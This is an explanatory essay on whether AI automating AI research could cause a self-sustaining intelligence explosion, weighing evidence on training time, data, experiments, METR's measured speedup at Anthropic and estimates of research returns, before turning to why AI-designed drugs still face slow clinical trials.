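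Eth and Davidson suggest several ways round this delay. Better tools, better prompts and short rounds of extra training don't require a new model. In a particular area, a single technique often helps as much as increasing training compute fivefold, and occasionally as much as increasing it a hundredfold. But a company may run out of large gains from improving the same model and then have to train another.

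A company could also use gains in training efficiency to shorten its training runs. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company starts with two-month runs and makes training 30 times more efficient. It could use a factor of three to finish sooner and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. If three-month runs became three times shorter with every generation, all future runs would add up to four and a half months. If they became 10% shorter each time, the total would be two and a half years. Companies have so far preferred to use such gains to train better models, but Eth and Davidson expect this to change during an intelligence explosion, because a model that took three months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished.

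A company in a hurry could stop a training run early. A one-week run uses about a thirteenth of the computing of a three-month run on the same chips. If training efficiency triples every year, a common estimate for the years before 2024, ordinary progress would make up the difference in about two years and four months. At ten times that pace, it would take less than three months. So the delay from long training runs matters most at the beginning, before research has sped up much, and would be easier to avoid later.

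Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. They concede that the important improvements might need long training runs. Extra chips can't always shorten such runs. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far any of these methods can go.

### Data from quick tests and slow ones

Training also requires data, and AI companies have relied heavily on internet text and examples written by experts. According to a forecast that Chan and colleagues cite, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

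In mathematics and programming, models can now produce much of their own training data. A model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Faster chips speed up both the attempts and the checks, much as they did for AlphaZero. Parts of AI research work the same way. An agent that rewrites code to make it run faster can measure the result within minutes and try again.

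Results in other parts of AI research take much longer to check. To find out whether a new network design is better, researchers may have to train a large model with it. It's even harder to measure whether a model has good judgement about which questions to pursue. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to verify, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with new designs.

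Delays are even longer outside computing. A model that gets a test result every ten minutes could learn from more than 50,000 results in a row in a year, while one that waits three months for each experiment on living tissue gets four. Running many experiments at once would give it more results, but still in only four rounds. The software loop might therefore produce AI that is superhuman at programming and at improving AI but much less impressive at biology. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. They note that it could still spread to other fields, for example if an AI working on benchmarks discovered how to learn from far fewer examples. AI could then learn more from each slow experiment, although the experiment would take just as long.

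Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one analyst who thinks most progress in algorithms was really progress in data. They also cite an earlier study suggesting that better algorithms mainly let models learn more from the data they have. If the analyst is right, the loop depends on how quickly AI can create good exercises for itself. Some gains, such as those from filtering bad text out of the training data, can happen only once.

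METR (2026) published a note by two of that paper's authors, who had considered whether shortages of data, experiments or computing power might make an acceleration fizzle out. They didn't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### If researchers were ten times slower

Because there is so little direct evidence, some writers consider the reverse case. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. If so, it seems odd to expect little benefit from ten times as many researchers, or from researchers who work ten times as fast.

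Greenblatt and Lifland gave the fullest version of this argument in 2025. They compare an ordinary AI company with an enhanced one and a slower one. All three use the same total computing, measured in years of work by Nvidia's H100 chips.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
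| Their quality | Today's median | Today's mix | As good as the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is an enhanced version of NormalCorp whose AI researchers get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. SlowCorp differs from NormalCorp by roughly the same amount in the opposite direction. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's whole output in a tenth of its year, or about five weeks. They argue that going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed up progress by at least as much, so they estimate a speedup of at least ten, with a best guess of 20.

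The argument works only if gains and losses are roughly symmetrical, and a bottleneck makes them asymmetrical. Greenblatt and Lifland raise this problem themselves, using the example of a farm that needs both land and water. A hundredth of the water would greatly reduce the wheat harvest, but a hundred times as much would barely increase it. The ceiling formula gives the same pattern for research that starts with equal amounts of thinking and experiment.

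| ρ | Ceiling | With a tenth of the thinking | With ten times the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 5.5× slower | 1.8× faster |
| −0.4 | 6 | 4.1× slower | 2.4× faster |
| −0.2 | 32 | 3.6× slower | 2.8× faster |
| 0 | none | 3.2× slower | 3.2× faster |

With a lower ceiling, a company loses more from slower researchers and gains less from faster ones. Someone who believes experiments are a severe bottleneck should therefore expect slower researchers to be disastrous, and can agree with Chan and colleagues about the slowdown without expecting much from the speedup.

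Greenblatt and Lifland reply that present-day companies are unlikely to be at a special point where thinking and computing are in balance. The computing used for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, and researchers kept finding uses for it. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than people but have the same chips. These aliens could ask whether faster researchers, such as humans, would help them. Unless human speed is special, people shouldn't assume that the gains from faster thinking stop just above it.

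This is a reasonable challenge to anyone confident that faster researchers would add little, but it can't show where the gains stop. As one reader objected, the growth in computing is also weaker evidence than it looks if the experiments had to grow along with the models. Another reader pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per employee, with working methods designed for a few thousand. It couldn't finish a normal training run in a week. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated its experiments long ago and would do much better, so part of SlowCorp's failure comes from the sudden change. AutomatedCorp would face a sudden change too, but its staff would have 50 years to adapt.

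The argument also changes speed, numbers and talent all at once, so it can't say how much speed alone is worth.

A company could find out more by running experiments. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power or, much more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But doubling is too small a change to show the limit on these gains.

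A company can run a wider test with AI researchers by giving one group of agents a thousand times as much thinking as another, but the same computing power for experiments. If the speedup has a ceiling of six, the first group should progress about five times as fast as the second. If there is no ceiling, it should progress about 32 times as fast. The extra thinking would use a lot of chips, so the company would probably have to run the test on small models, and the result might not hold for large ones.

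## AI research: how much it had sped up by late 2026

Until 2026, arguments about faster AI research relied mostly on hypothetical companies and on spending data from before AI did much of the work. In November 2026, METR published a measurement from inside Anthropic. METR judged that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI had become the main reason. Anthropic's staff felt that AI made them about twelve times faster at their own work.

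### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The equivalent of two and a half METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased models, which METR didn't test itself. METR took no payment for the work.

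Most of METR's assessment team concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger. When METR included other companies'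 models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more ideas with AI. AI mostly helped people do research. It could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

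Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence against the view that a shortage of experiments will soon stop the gains, but outsiders cannot check it.

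Anthropic was more cautious at first, describing the speedup from AI in its public August risk report as significant but still less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

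Anthropic meets that threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In its filing to sell shares, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what current models had done. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that AI was speeding up the research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. Estimates run from 1.3 to 3, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters more for what the company's policy requires it to do than for understanding the speedup.

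### Longer tasks and less supervision

METR also tracks AI's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the model's speed. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

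Work inside companies is messier than these tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At a ratio of 33, a ten-hour horizon on a benchmark would mean about 18 minutes in practice. The gap was also growing, so a short doubling time on benchmarks doesn't show that the projects companies can hand to AI are getting longer at the same rate.

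AI researchers are handing more of their work to AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The second figure is more informative, because a person may still have decided what the AI-written code should do and checked whether it worked.

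### Faster tasks, faster staff and faster progress

Setting up an experiment in two hours instead of two days makes one task much faster, but not the rest of an employee's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as the company finding its AI exactly as useful as having no AI but technical employees who did everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were then achieving this, although a company survey had reported a fourfold gain.

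The eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic doesn't show how much research sped up. Kwa, who analysed the rise, reasoned that if each piece of code still required the same amount of other work, and that work had taken half of a researcher's time, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that people changed how they work, for example by writing code to test many more ideas. If they find good ideas about as often as before, much of the extra code is worth less than the old code.

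Progress responds even more slowly, because better models also depend on chips. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, infers the speedup in staff that would explain a doubling of progress.

Suppose better algorithms and more training compute normally contribute a factor of three each per year, for a combined factor of nine. For progress to go twice as fast, one year has to bring two years' worth, a factor of 81. Training compute still contributes only three, so algorithms have to contribute 27, which is three years' normal algorithmic progress in one year. Cotra's range for this step is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

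Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that progress in algorithms follows the square root of labour times experiments, as in the earlier formula with ρ at zero. If the supply of experiments grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final guess is that AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold.

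So researchers who did everything ten times faster would produce progress twice as fast. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring whether a tenfold speedup gives ten times the result, but Cotra derived the tenfold figure from METR's twofold one by assuming how much experiments matter. The only separate support is the staff's own figure of twelve, which METR treats as very loose evidence because it is an average from informal emoji polls. METR (2025) had found that developers could feel faster with AI while taking longer, and METR (2026) later criticised an Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing.

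If the need for experiments limits algorithmic progress to six times its earlier pace, tripling that pace would take about 22 times the labour, while a limit of two would make tripling impossible. If METR's central estimate is right and nearly all of the acceleration came from AI, the lowest limits that economists have proposed look too low for AI research. But if overall progress was only 1.3 times as fast, algorithms needed to improve 1.6 times as fast, which four times the labour could achieve even under a limit of two.

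### What r measures

Progress can speed up without the speedup being self-sustaining. A self-sustaining speedup would continue even if the numbers of chips and staff stopped growing. Anthropic was adding both during the year that METR measured.

The usual test is *r*, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once. If *g*_A is the past growth rate of efficiency and *g*_R the growth rate of research effort, and both have been steady, then

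r = g_A / g_R

In the toy model of AI researchers writing papers, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings get quicker only if *r* is above 1.

Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists an older estimate of 0.83 from computer chess and calculates a new one of 1.07. The table shows the toy model's results for these values.

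| Value of r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Doublings until the pace is tenfold | Total time, if the first doubling takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 15% longer | never | – |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 51 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 20 | 2 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 7 | 10 months |

The size of *r* matters as much as whether it exceeds 1. An *r* just above 1 meets the definition of a self-sustaining acceleration, but the acceleration is mild. Forethought puts the limit on software improvement at roughly a trillionfold, which is only about 40 doublings. At an *r* of 1.07, progress would be about six times as fast at that limit as at the start.

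Chan and colleagues calculate that with *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, AI progress would become ten times as fast as in 2026 within about a year and a half of full automation. They assume that AI can do all of the research, that *r* stays constant as easy ideas run out, and that no other bottleneck appears, such as chips for experiments or the length of training runs. The estimates of *r* come from periods when people did the research. If a million copies of one AI duplicate each other's work more than human researchers did, the true value of *r* would be lower.

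### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues don't assume full automation. They multiply *r* by the percentage gain in research effort when AI becomes 1% more capable, and by the percentage gain in capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the public index that Anthropic modelled its own on. Given existing data for the other quantities, the condition is met only if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a rise of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. That makes the product of the three numbers only about 0.6, so an acceleration would fade if chips and staff stopped growing.

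This is compatible with METR's finding that progress had doubled, because a loop with a strength of 0.6 still adds to progress while a company keeps buying chips and hiring. But the calculation is from September and covers a period that began when coding agents were much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues say the return per point has been rising, and Chan and colleagues think gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

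Forecasters at the AI Futures Project agree about the direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive model. They infer that each recent point must have added more to research productivity than the one before, and they now expect that in 2027 AI researchers will be good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff. They may be right, but their main reason for changing the forecast was METR's report on one company, and their estimate would be much smaller if the true speedup was 1.3.

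A return that is rising now could also fall later, as in the example that Cunningham and colleagues give of a system with two necessary parts whose computing costs add up. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the parts and *A* is the efficiency of the whole, then

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose both parts start with an efficiency of 2, so *A* is 1/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1. If AI makes the second part ten times as efficient, *A* rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. With unlimited progress on the second part, *A* approaches 1/0.5 = 2.

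The formula also shows that the loop weakens as the second part improves. At the start, a 1% improvement in the second part improves the whole by 0.5%. After the tenfold gain, the second part makes up only an eleventh of the total, so a further 1% improvement in it improves the whole by about 0.09%. A loop that was comfortably self-sustaining at the start could fall well below the threshold, unless AI began to improve the first part too.

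### Two conditions instead of one

Most calculations of *r* treat research as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year students would do better research than one of the field's leading scientists. His model separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing), and both have to improve fast enough.

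If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. Let *L* be the number of human researchers, α the share of tasks that AI can do and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Even with unlimited computing, research capacity can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

When σ is zero, the formula gives Amdahl's limit, so automating half of the tasks can at most double the pace of research. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which raises that limit to about six times. For the 26% of Anthropic's work that its AI did with little supervision, the limit would be about 2.2 times. A tenfold gain would have to come largely from AI helping people with the other 74%, and the formula doesn't include that help.

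If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to run all of them. The company has no more AI labour than before, and each kind of task gets less of it.

Efficiency has to grow faster than research effort, so the ratio of their growth rates, like *r*, has to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates that AI's efficiency on a fixed task grows about 2.5-fold a year, mainly from the fall in computing needed to run a model that reaches a given score on science questions. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

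Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. He attributes slightly less than half of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to more training compute. The result is 3.45 on a scale where 1 is enough, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

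| Outcome | Share of 200,000 simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

The 49% figure is the share of simulations that produce a software intelligence explosion when each input varies across the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, so a shortage of computing for either could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold.

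He is more confident that efficiency is the bottleneck, because it was the lower of the two numbers in 80% of simulations. This depends on the time horizon being a fair measure of what AI can do, which there is reason to doubt. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If some research tasks need judgement that AI lacks, AI with a longer horizon still won't automate them, however little time they take. The true figure for capability could then be much lower than 3.45.

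### Why the estimates differ

The three papers disagree less than their results suggest, because they describe different situations. Chan and colleagues consider what would happen once AI did all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli extrapolates from recent rates of automation and efficiency. The loop could be below the threshold in 2026, close to it if trends continue, and well above it after full automation.

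They also use different data, and *r* is very sensitive to which data are used. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold a year for the first phase of training small models to tenfold a year for everything combined. Research effort could have grown with the number of staff, or with the stock of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Dividing one growth rate by the other, on a logarithmic scale, gives the following values of *r*.

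| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort grew with staff (2.4-fold) | r if effort grew with chips (3.3-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.07 | 0.77 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 1.9 |

The true growth in effort probably lies between the two columns, since companies spend on both researchers and chips. Even so, the evidence is consistent with anything from a feedback loop that fades to one that makes progress ten times as fast within months.

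The most useful measurement would be how fast the leading models are becoming more efficient. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his simulations end in an explosion, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth ended in an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Cunningham and colleagues also count this rate among the most important unknowns. Outsiders have poor estimates of it for models released since 2024 because companies no longer reveal how much computing they used. Knowing how each company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AIs that do research would also help.

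At least one company has much of this information. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted them, along with other figures.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

All of these calculations concern AI's ability to improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability and distinguish it from the broad capabilities that determine how useful AI is in the rest of the economy. Their condition for a self-sustaining loop includes only the narrow kind, so an AI that was very good at making training cheaper could keep the loop going even if it learned nothing about running a hospital.

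The two may still improve together, since narrow abilities would probably include much of programming and mathematics. But the doubling METR found applies only to well-specified tasks, and the models' failures at designing evaluations suggest that their judgement is improving more slowly, even within AI research.

Whether broad capabilities accelerate depends on how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds to them, which may change as efficiency grows. Suppose AI research becomes ten times faster, so that algorithms double in efficiency every three weeks instead of every seven months. If each doubling now improves AI's work in biology by only a tenth as much, because the data it needs come from slow experiments, AI will get better at biology at the same pace as before.

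## Medicine: fast design and slow trials

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design two days later. The United States authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence came out. Nearly all of that time went on making doses, injecting volunteers and waiting to see who fell ill.

### Two days out of 342

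Gigafact gives the dates up to the first injection, and the later ones come from Moderna's announcements.

| Step | Finished in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first batch for human trials | 7 February | 25 |
| Checking and shipping the batch | 24 February | 17 |
| Preparing the first trial, up to the first injection | 16 March | 21 |
| Early trials, up to the start of the large one | 27 July | 133 |
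| Large trial, up to its first results | 16 November | 112 |
| More follow-up, application and review | 18 December | 32 |

If design had been instant, the vaccine would have taken 340 days, about 0.6% faster. Taking ten times as long to design it would have added only 18 days, or about 5%.

The design took only two days partly because other people had already spent years on the slow experiments. Moderna had tested mRNA vaccines on more than 2,000 volunteers in nine trials since December 2015. Researchers studying related coronaviruses had also learned how to hold the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, in the shape the immune system needs to recognize.

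Several things shortened the other 340 days. Companies normally finish one phase of testing and study the results before deciding whether to pay for the next, but Moderna began its second phase in late May, while still following volunteers from the first, and started a trial of 30,000 people in July. It also made doses before it knew whether the vaccine worked. Much of the money at risk was public. The US government committed up to $955 million to development and had ordered 200 million doses by the day of authorisation (Moderna, 2020).

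Because manufacturing had started early, the company could deliver 17.8 million doses by the end of December, it told the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021). That was enough to give two doses to about 3% of Americans. The company expected to reach 100 million doses only at the end of March, so production limited the pace of vaccination for months after authorisation.

Half of the volunteers received a placebo, and researchers waited for people in both groups to catch the virus. Health Desk reports that 196 did, 185 on placebo and 11 on the vaccine, so the vaccine prevented about 94% of infections that caused illness. If the virus had been a tenth as common, reaching 196 cases among the same volunteers would have taken roughly ten times as long.

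Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months instead of nine. Nine months is the time from the first injection of Moderna's vaccine to its authorisation. But volunteers received their second dose 28 days after the first, and the large trial counted cases only from two weeks after that. Even if the large trial had begun at once, two months would have left 18 days to observe infections. Regulators could have met that deadline by accepting antibody levels as proof that the vaccine worked, or by letting researchers infect vaccinated volunteers on purpose. Either option would have given up some certainty or safety for speed, and faster thinking would not have changed that trade-off.

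### From a molecule to a medicine

Most drugs take far longer. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reproduces figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the size, length and pass rate of each phase of human testing. The trade group BIO followed drugs in trials from 2011 to 2020 and measured how long they spent at each stage.

| Stage | People | Length of a trial (FDA) | Average time at this stage (BIO) | Share that move on (FDA) | Share that move on (BIO) |
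|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 20–100 | Several months | 2.3 years | 70% | 52% |
| Phase 2: signs that it works | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 3.6 years | 33% | 29% |
| Phase 3: comparison on a large scale | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 3.3 years | 25–30% | 58% |
| Review by the regulator | – | – | 1.3 years | – | 91% |

The two sources differ on Phase 3, but either way only 6–8% of the drugs that enter human trials reach patients. BIO's stages add up to 10.5 years, not including the time it takes to find the drug. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites a total of up to 15 years and $2.6 billion.

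Failures account for much of the cost. In 2010 researchers at Eli Lilly estimated that testing one drug cost about $15 million in Phase 1, $40 million in Phase 2 and $150 million in Phase 3. Costs have risen since, but at those prices and BIO's pass rates, each approved drug requires about $190 million of Phase 1 trials, $260 million of Phase 2 and $280 million of Phase 3. Phase 2 costs nearly as much as Phase 3 per approved drug because so many drugs enter it and fail.

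The delays have different causes, and it matters which is which, because an organisation can remove some of them and nobody can remove others.

| Delay | Kind | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a disease to progress or come back | Biological | An earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome |
| Enrolling enough patients to tell a benefit from chance | Statistical | A drug with a larger effect, or patients likelier to respond |
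| Finding hospitals, agreeing contracts and passing ethics review | Institutional | Standard contracts and a single shared review |
| Recruiting patients who qualify | Partly institutional, partly a matter of how rare the disease is | Better records, more hospitals |
| Waiting for the regulator | Institutional | More reviewers, or reading the data as they arrive |

BIO's figures suggest that the institutional part is large. The FDA says a Phase 2 trial lasts at most two years, yet the average drug spends 3.6 years in Phase 2. Some of the difference comes from companies running one trial after another, and some from planning, raising money and waiting for a decision.

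The statistical delay depends strongly on how well the drug works. Let *d* be the average benefit divided by the normal spread between patients (the standard deviation). To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual threshold, a trial needs about

n = 16 / d²

patients in each of its two groups. A drug that shifts patients by half a standard deviation needs 64 per group, but one that shifts them by a tenth needs 1,600. If the hospitals involved can enrol 100 patients a month, the first trial fills up in under six weeks and the second in 32 months. Amodei makes the same point in words when he blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work. A smarter designer who found a drug five times as effective would therefore shorten the trial too, without touching a single regulation.

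Shaywitz (2026) observes in *AI in Drug R&D* that no amount of computing can make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster, so researchers still have to wait to learn whether a drug worked.

### What drugs designed with AI have achieved

By October 2026 the FDA had fully approved no drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Its Phase 3 programme included nearly 3,000 people (HCPLive, *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?*, 2026). In June it beat Sotyktu, a rival pill that works in the same way, in a direct comparison (Gardner, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026). The FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

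Zasocitinib is a success, but it is doubtful as an example of AI drug discovery. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and there is no agreed standard for what counts as AI-discovered. The drug is a better example of how long the later stages take. The Japanese company Takeda agreed to buy it in December 2022, after a successful Phase 2 trial, and more than four years will have passed between that deal and the FDA's decision.

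Rentosertib has a stronger claim to the label. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target protein for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a molecule that blocks that protein. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company went from target to a candidate for testing in roughly 18 months. This usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*. If four years became one and a half, and the 10.5 years of trials and review stayed the same, the total would fall from 14.5 years to 12. By Amdahl's law, a 2.7-fold speedup of the first stage would make the whole process 1.2 times faster.

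In a Phase 2a trial in China, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air in one breath at the end than at the start, while those on placebo lost 20.3, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. A difference of almost 120 millilitres would matter to patients. But each group had only about 18 people, and the trial was mainly meant to check safety, so a larger trial could easily find a smaller benefit or none.

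Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial.

Bilodeau reports that the few AI drugs tested so far have passed Phase 1 more often than ordinary ones, but that the advantage might not last. In the best-known count, published by Jayatunga and colleagues in 2024, 21 of 24 AI drugs had passed Phase 1 and 4 of 10 had passed Phase 2. The Phase 2 rate of 40% is above the usual 29%, but with so few drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

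One would expect an advantage that stops after Phase 1 if AI were better at chemistry than at understanding disease. Phase 1 mostly tests whether people can take the molecule safely and whether it behaves in the body as planned. Phase 2 also tests whether the protein it targets has much to do with the illness. A 2026 paper co-written by Shaywitz in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) adds that investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade and that very few of the medicines have moved beyond Phase 2.

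Primack and Rychlewski mention a different kind of late-stage exception. Moderna and Merck use AI to choose targets in each cancer patient's tumour, and their treatment met its main goals in a Phase 3 trial, delaying the return of the disease. The design work has to be repeated for each patient while the patient waits. The treatment would be impossible without fast design, though making the doses still takes weeks.

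### Choosing better or choosing faster

Shaywitz and his co-authors modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at each stage of drug development. Higher success rates in clinical trials, especially around Phase 2, made the most difference.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose one team develops drugs one at a time, spending four years finding each and then taking it through BIO's stages until it fails or wins approval. Suppose also that failures take as long as successes.

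| Change | Years of the team's work per approved drug |
|---|---|
| None | 110 |
| Finding a drug takes 1.5 years instead of 4 | 79 |
| Finding a drug takes no time | 60 |
| Phase 2 success doubles, from 29% to 58% | 59 |
| Phase 2 success doubles and finding a drug takes 1.5 years | 43 |

Doubling the success rate at one stage saves as much as making discovery instant. Real companies work on many drugs at once, so they don't wait a century for an approval, but they still pay for those years of staff and trials. The result depends on trials being slow. If each phase took half as long, faster discovery would save more than better selection.

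Better selection needs a test that predicts what will happen in patients. Jack Scannell, another co-author of the paper, calls this predictive validity. Imagine scoring *N* candidate drugs in a laboratory test and taking the best one into the clinic. If the score has a correlation of ρ with the drug's true benefit, and both follow the usual bell curve, the expected benefit of the winner is

ρ × m(N)

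where *m*(*N*) is the expected top score among *N* candidates, in standard deviations above the average.

| Candidates scored | Expected benefit if ρ = 0.3 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.93 |

With the weaker test, having a hundred times as many candidates raises the expected benefit from 0.75 to 1.16. The better test yields more than 1.16 with only the original hundred candidates. Faster AI moves a company down the table by giving it more candidates, but moving across to a better test usually requires new measurements on human tissue or patients.

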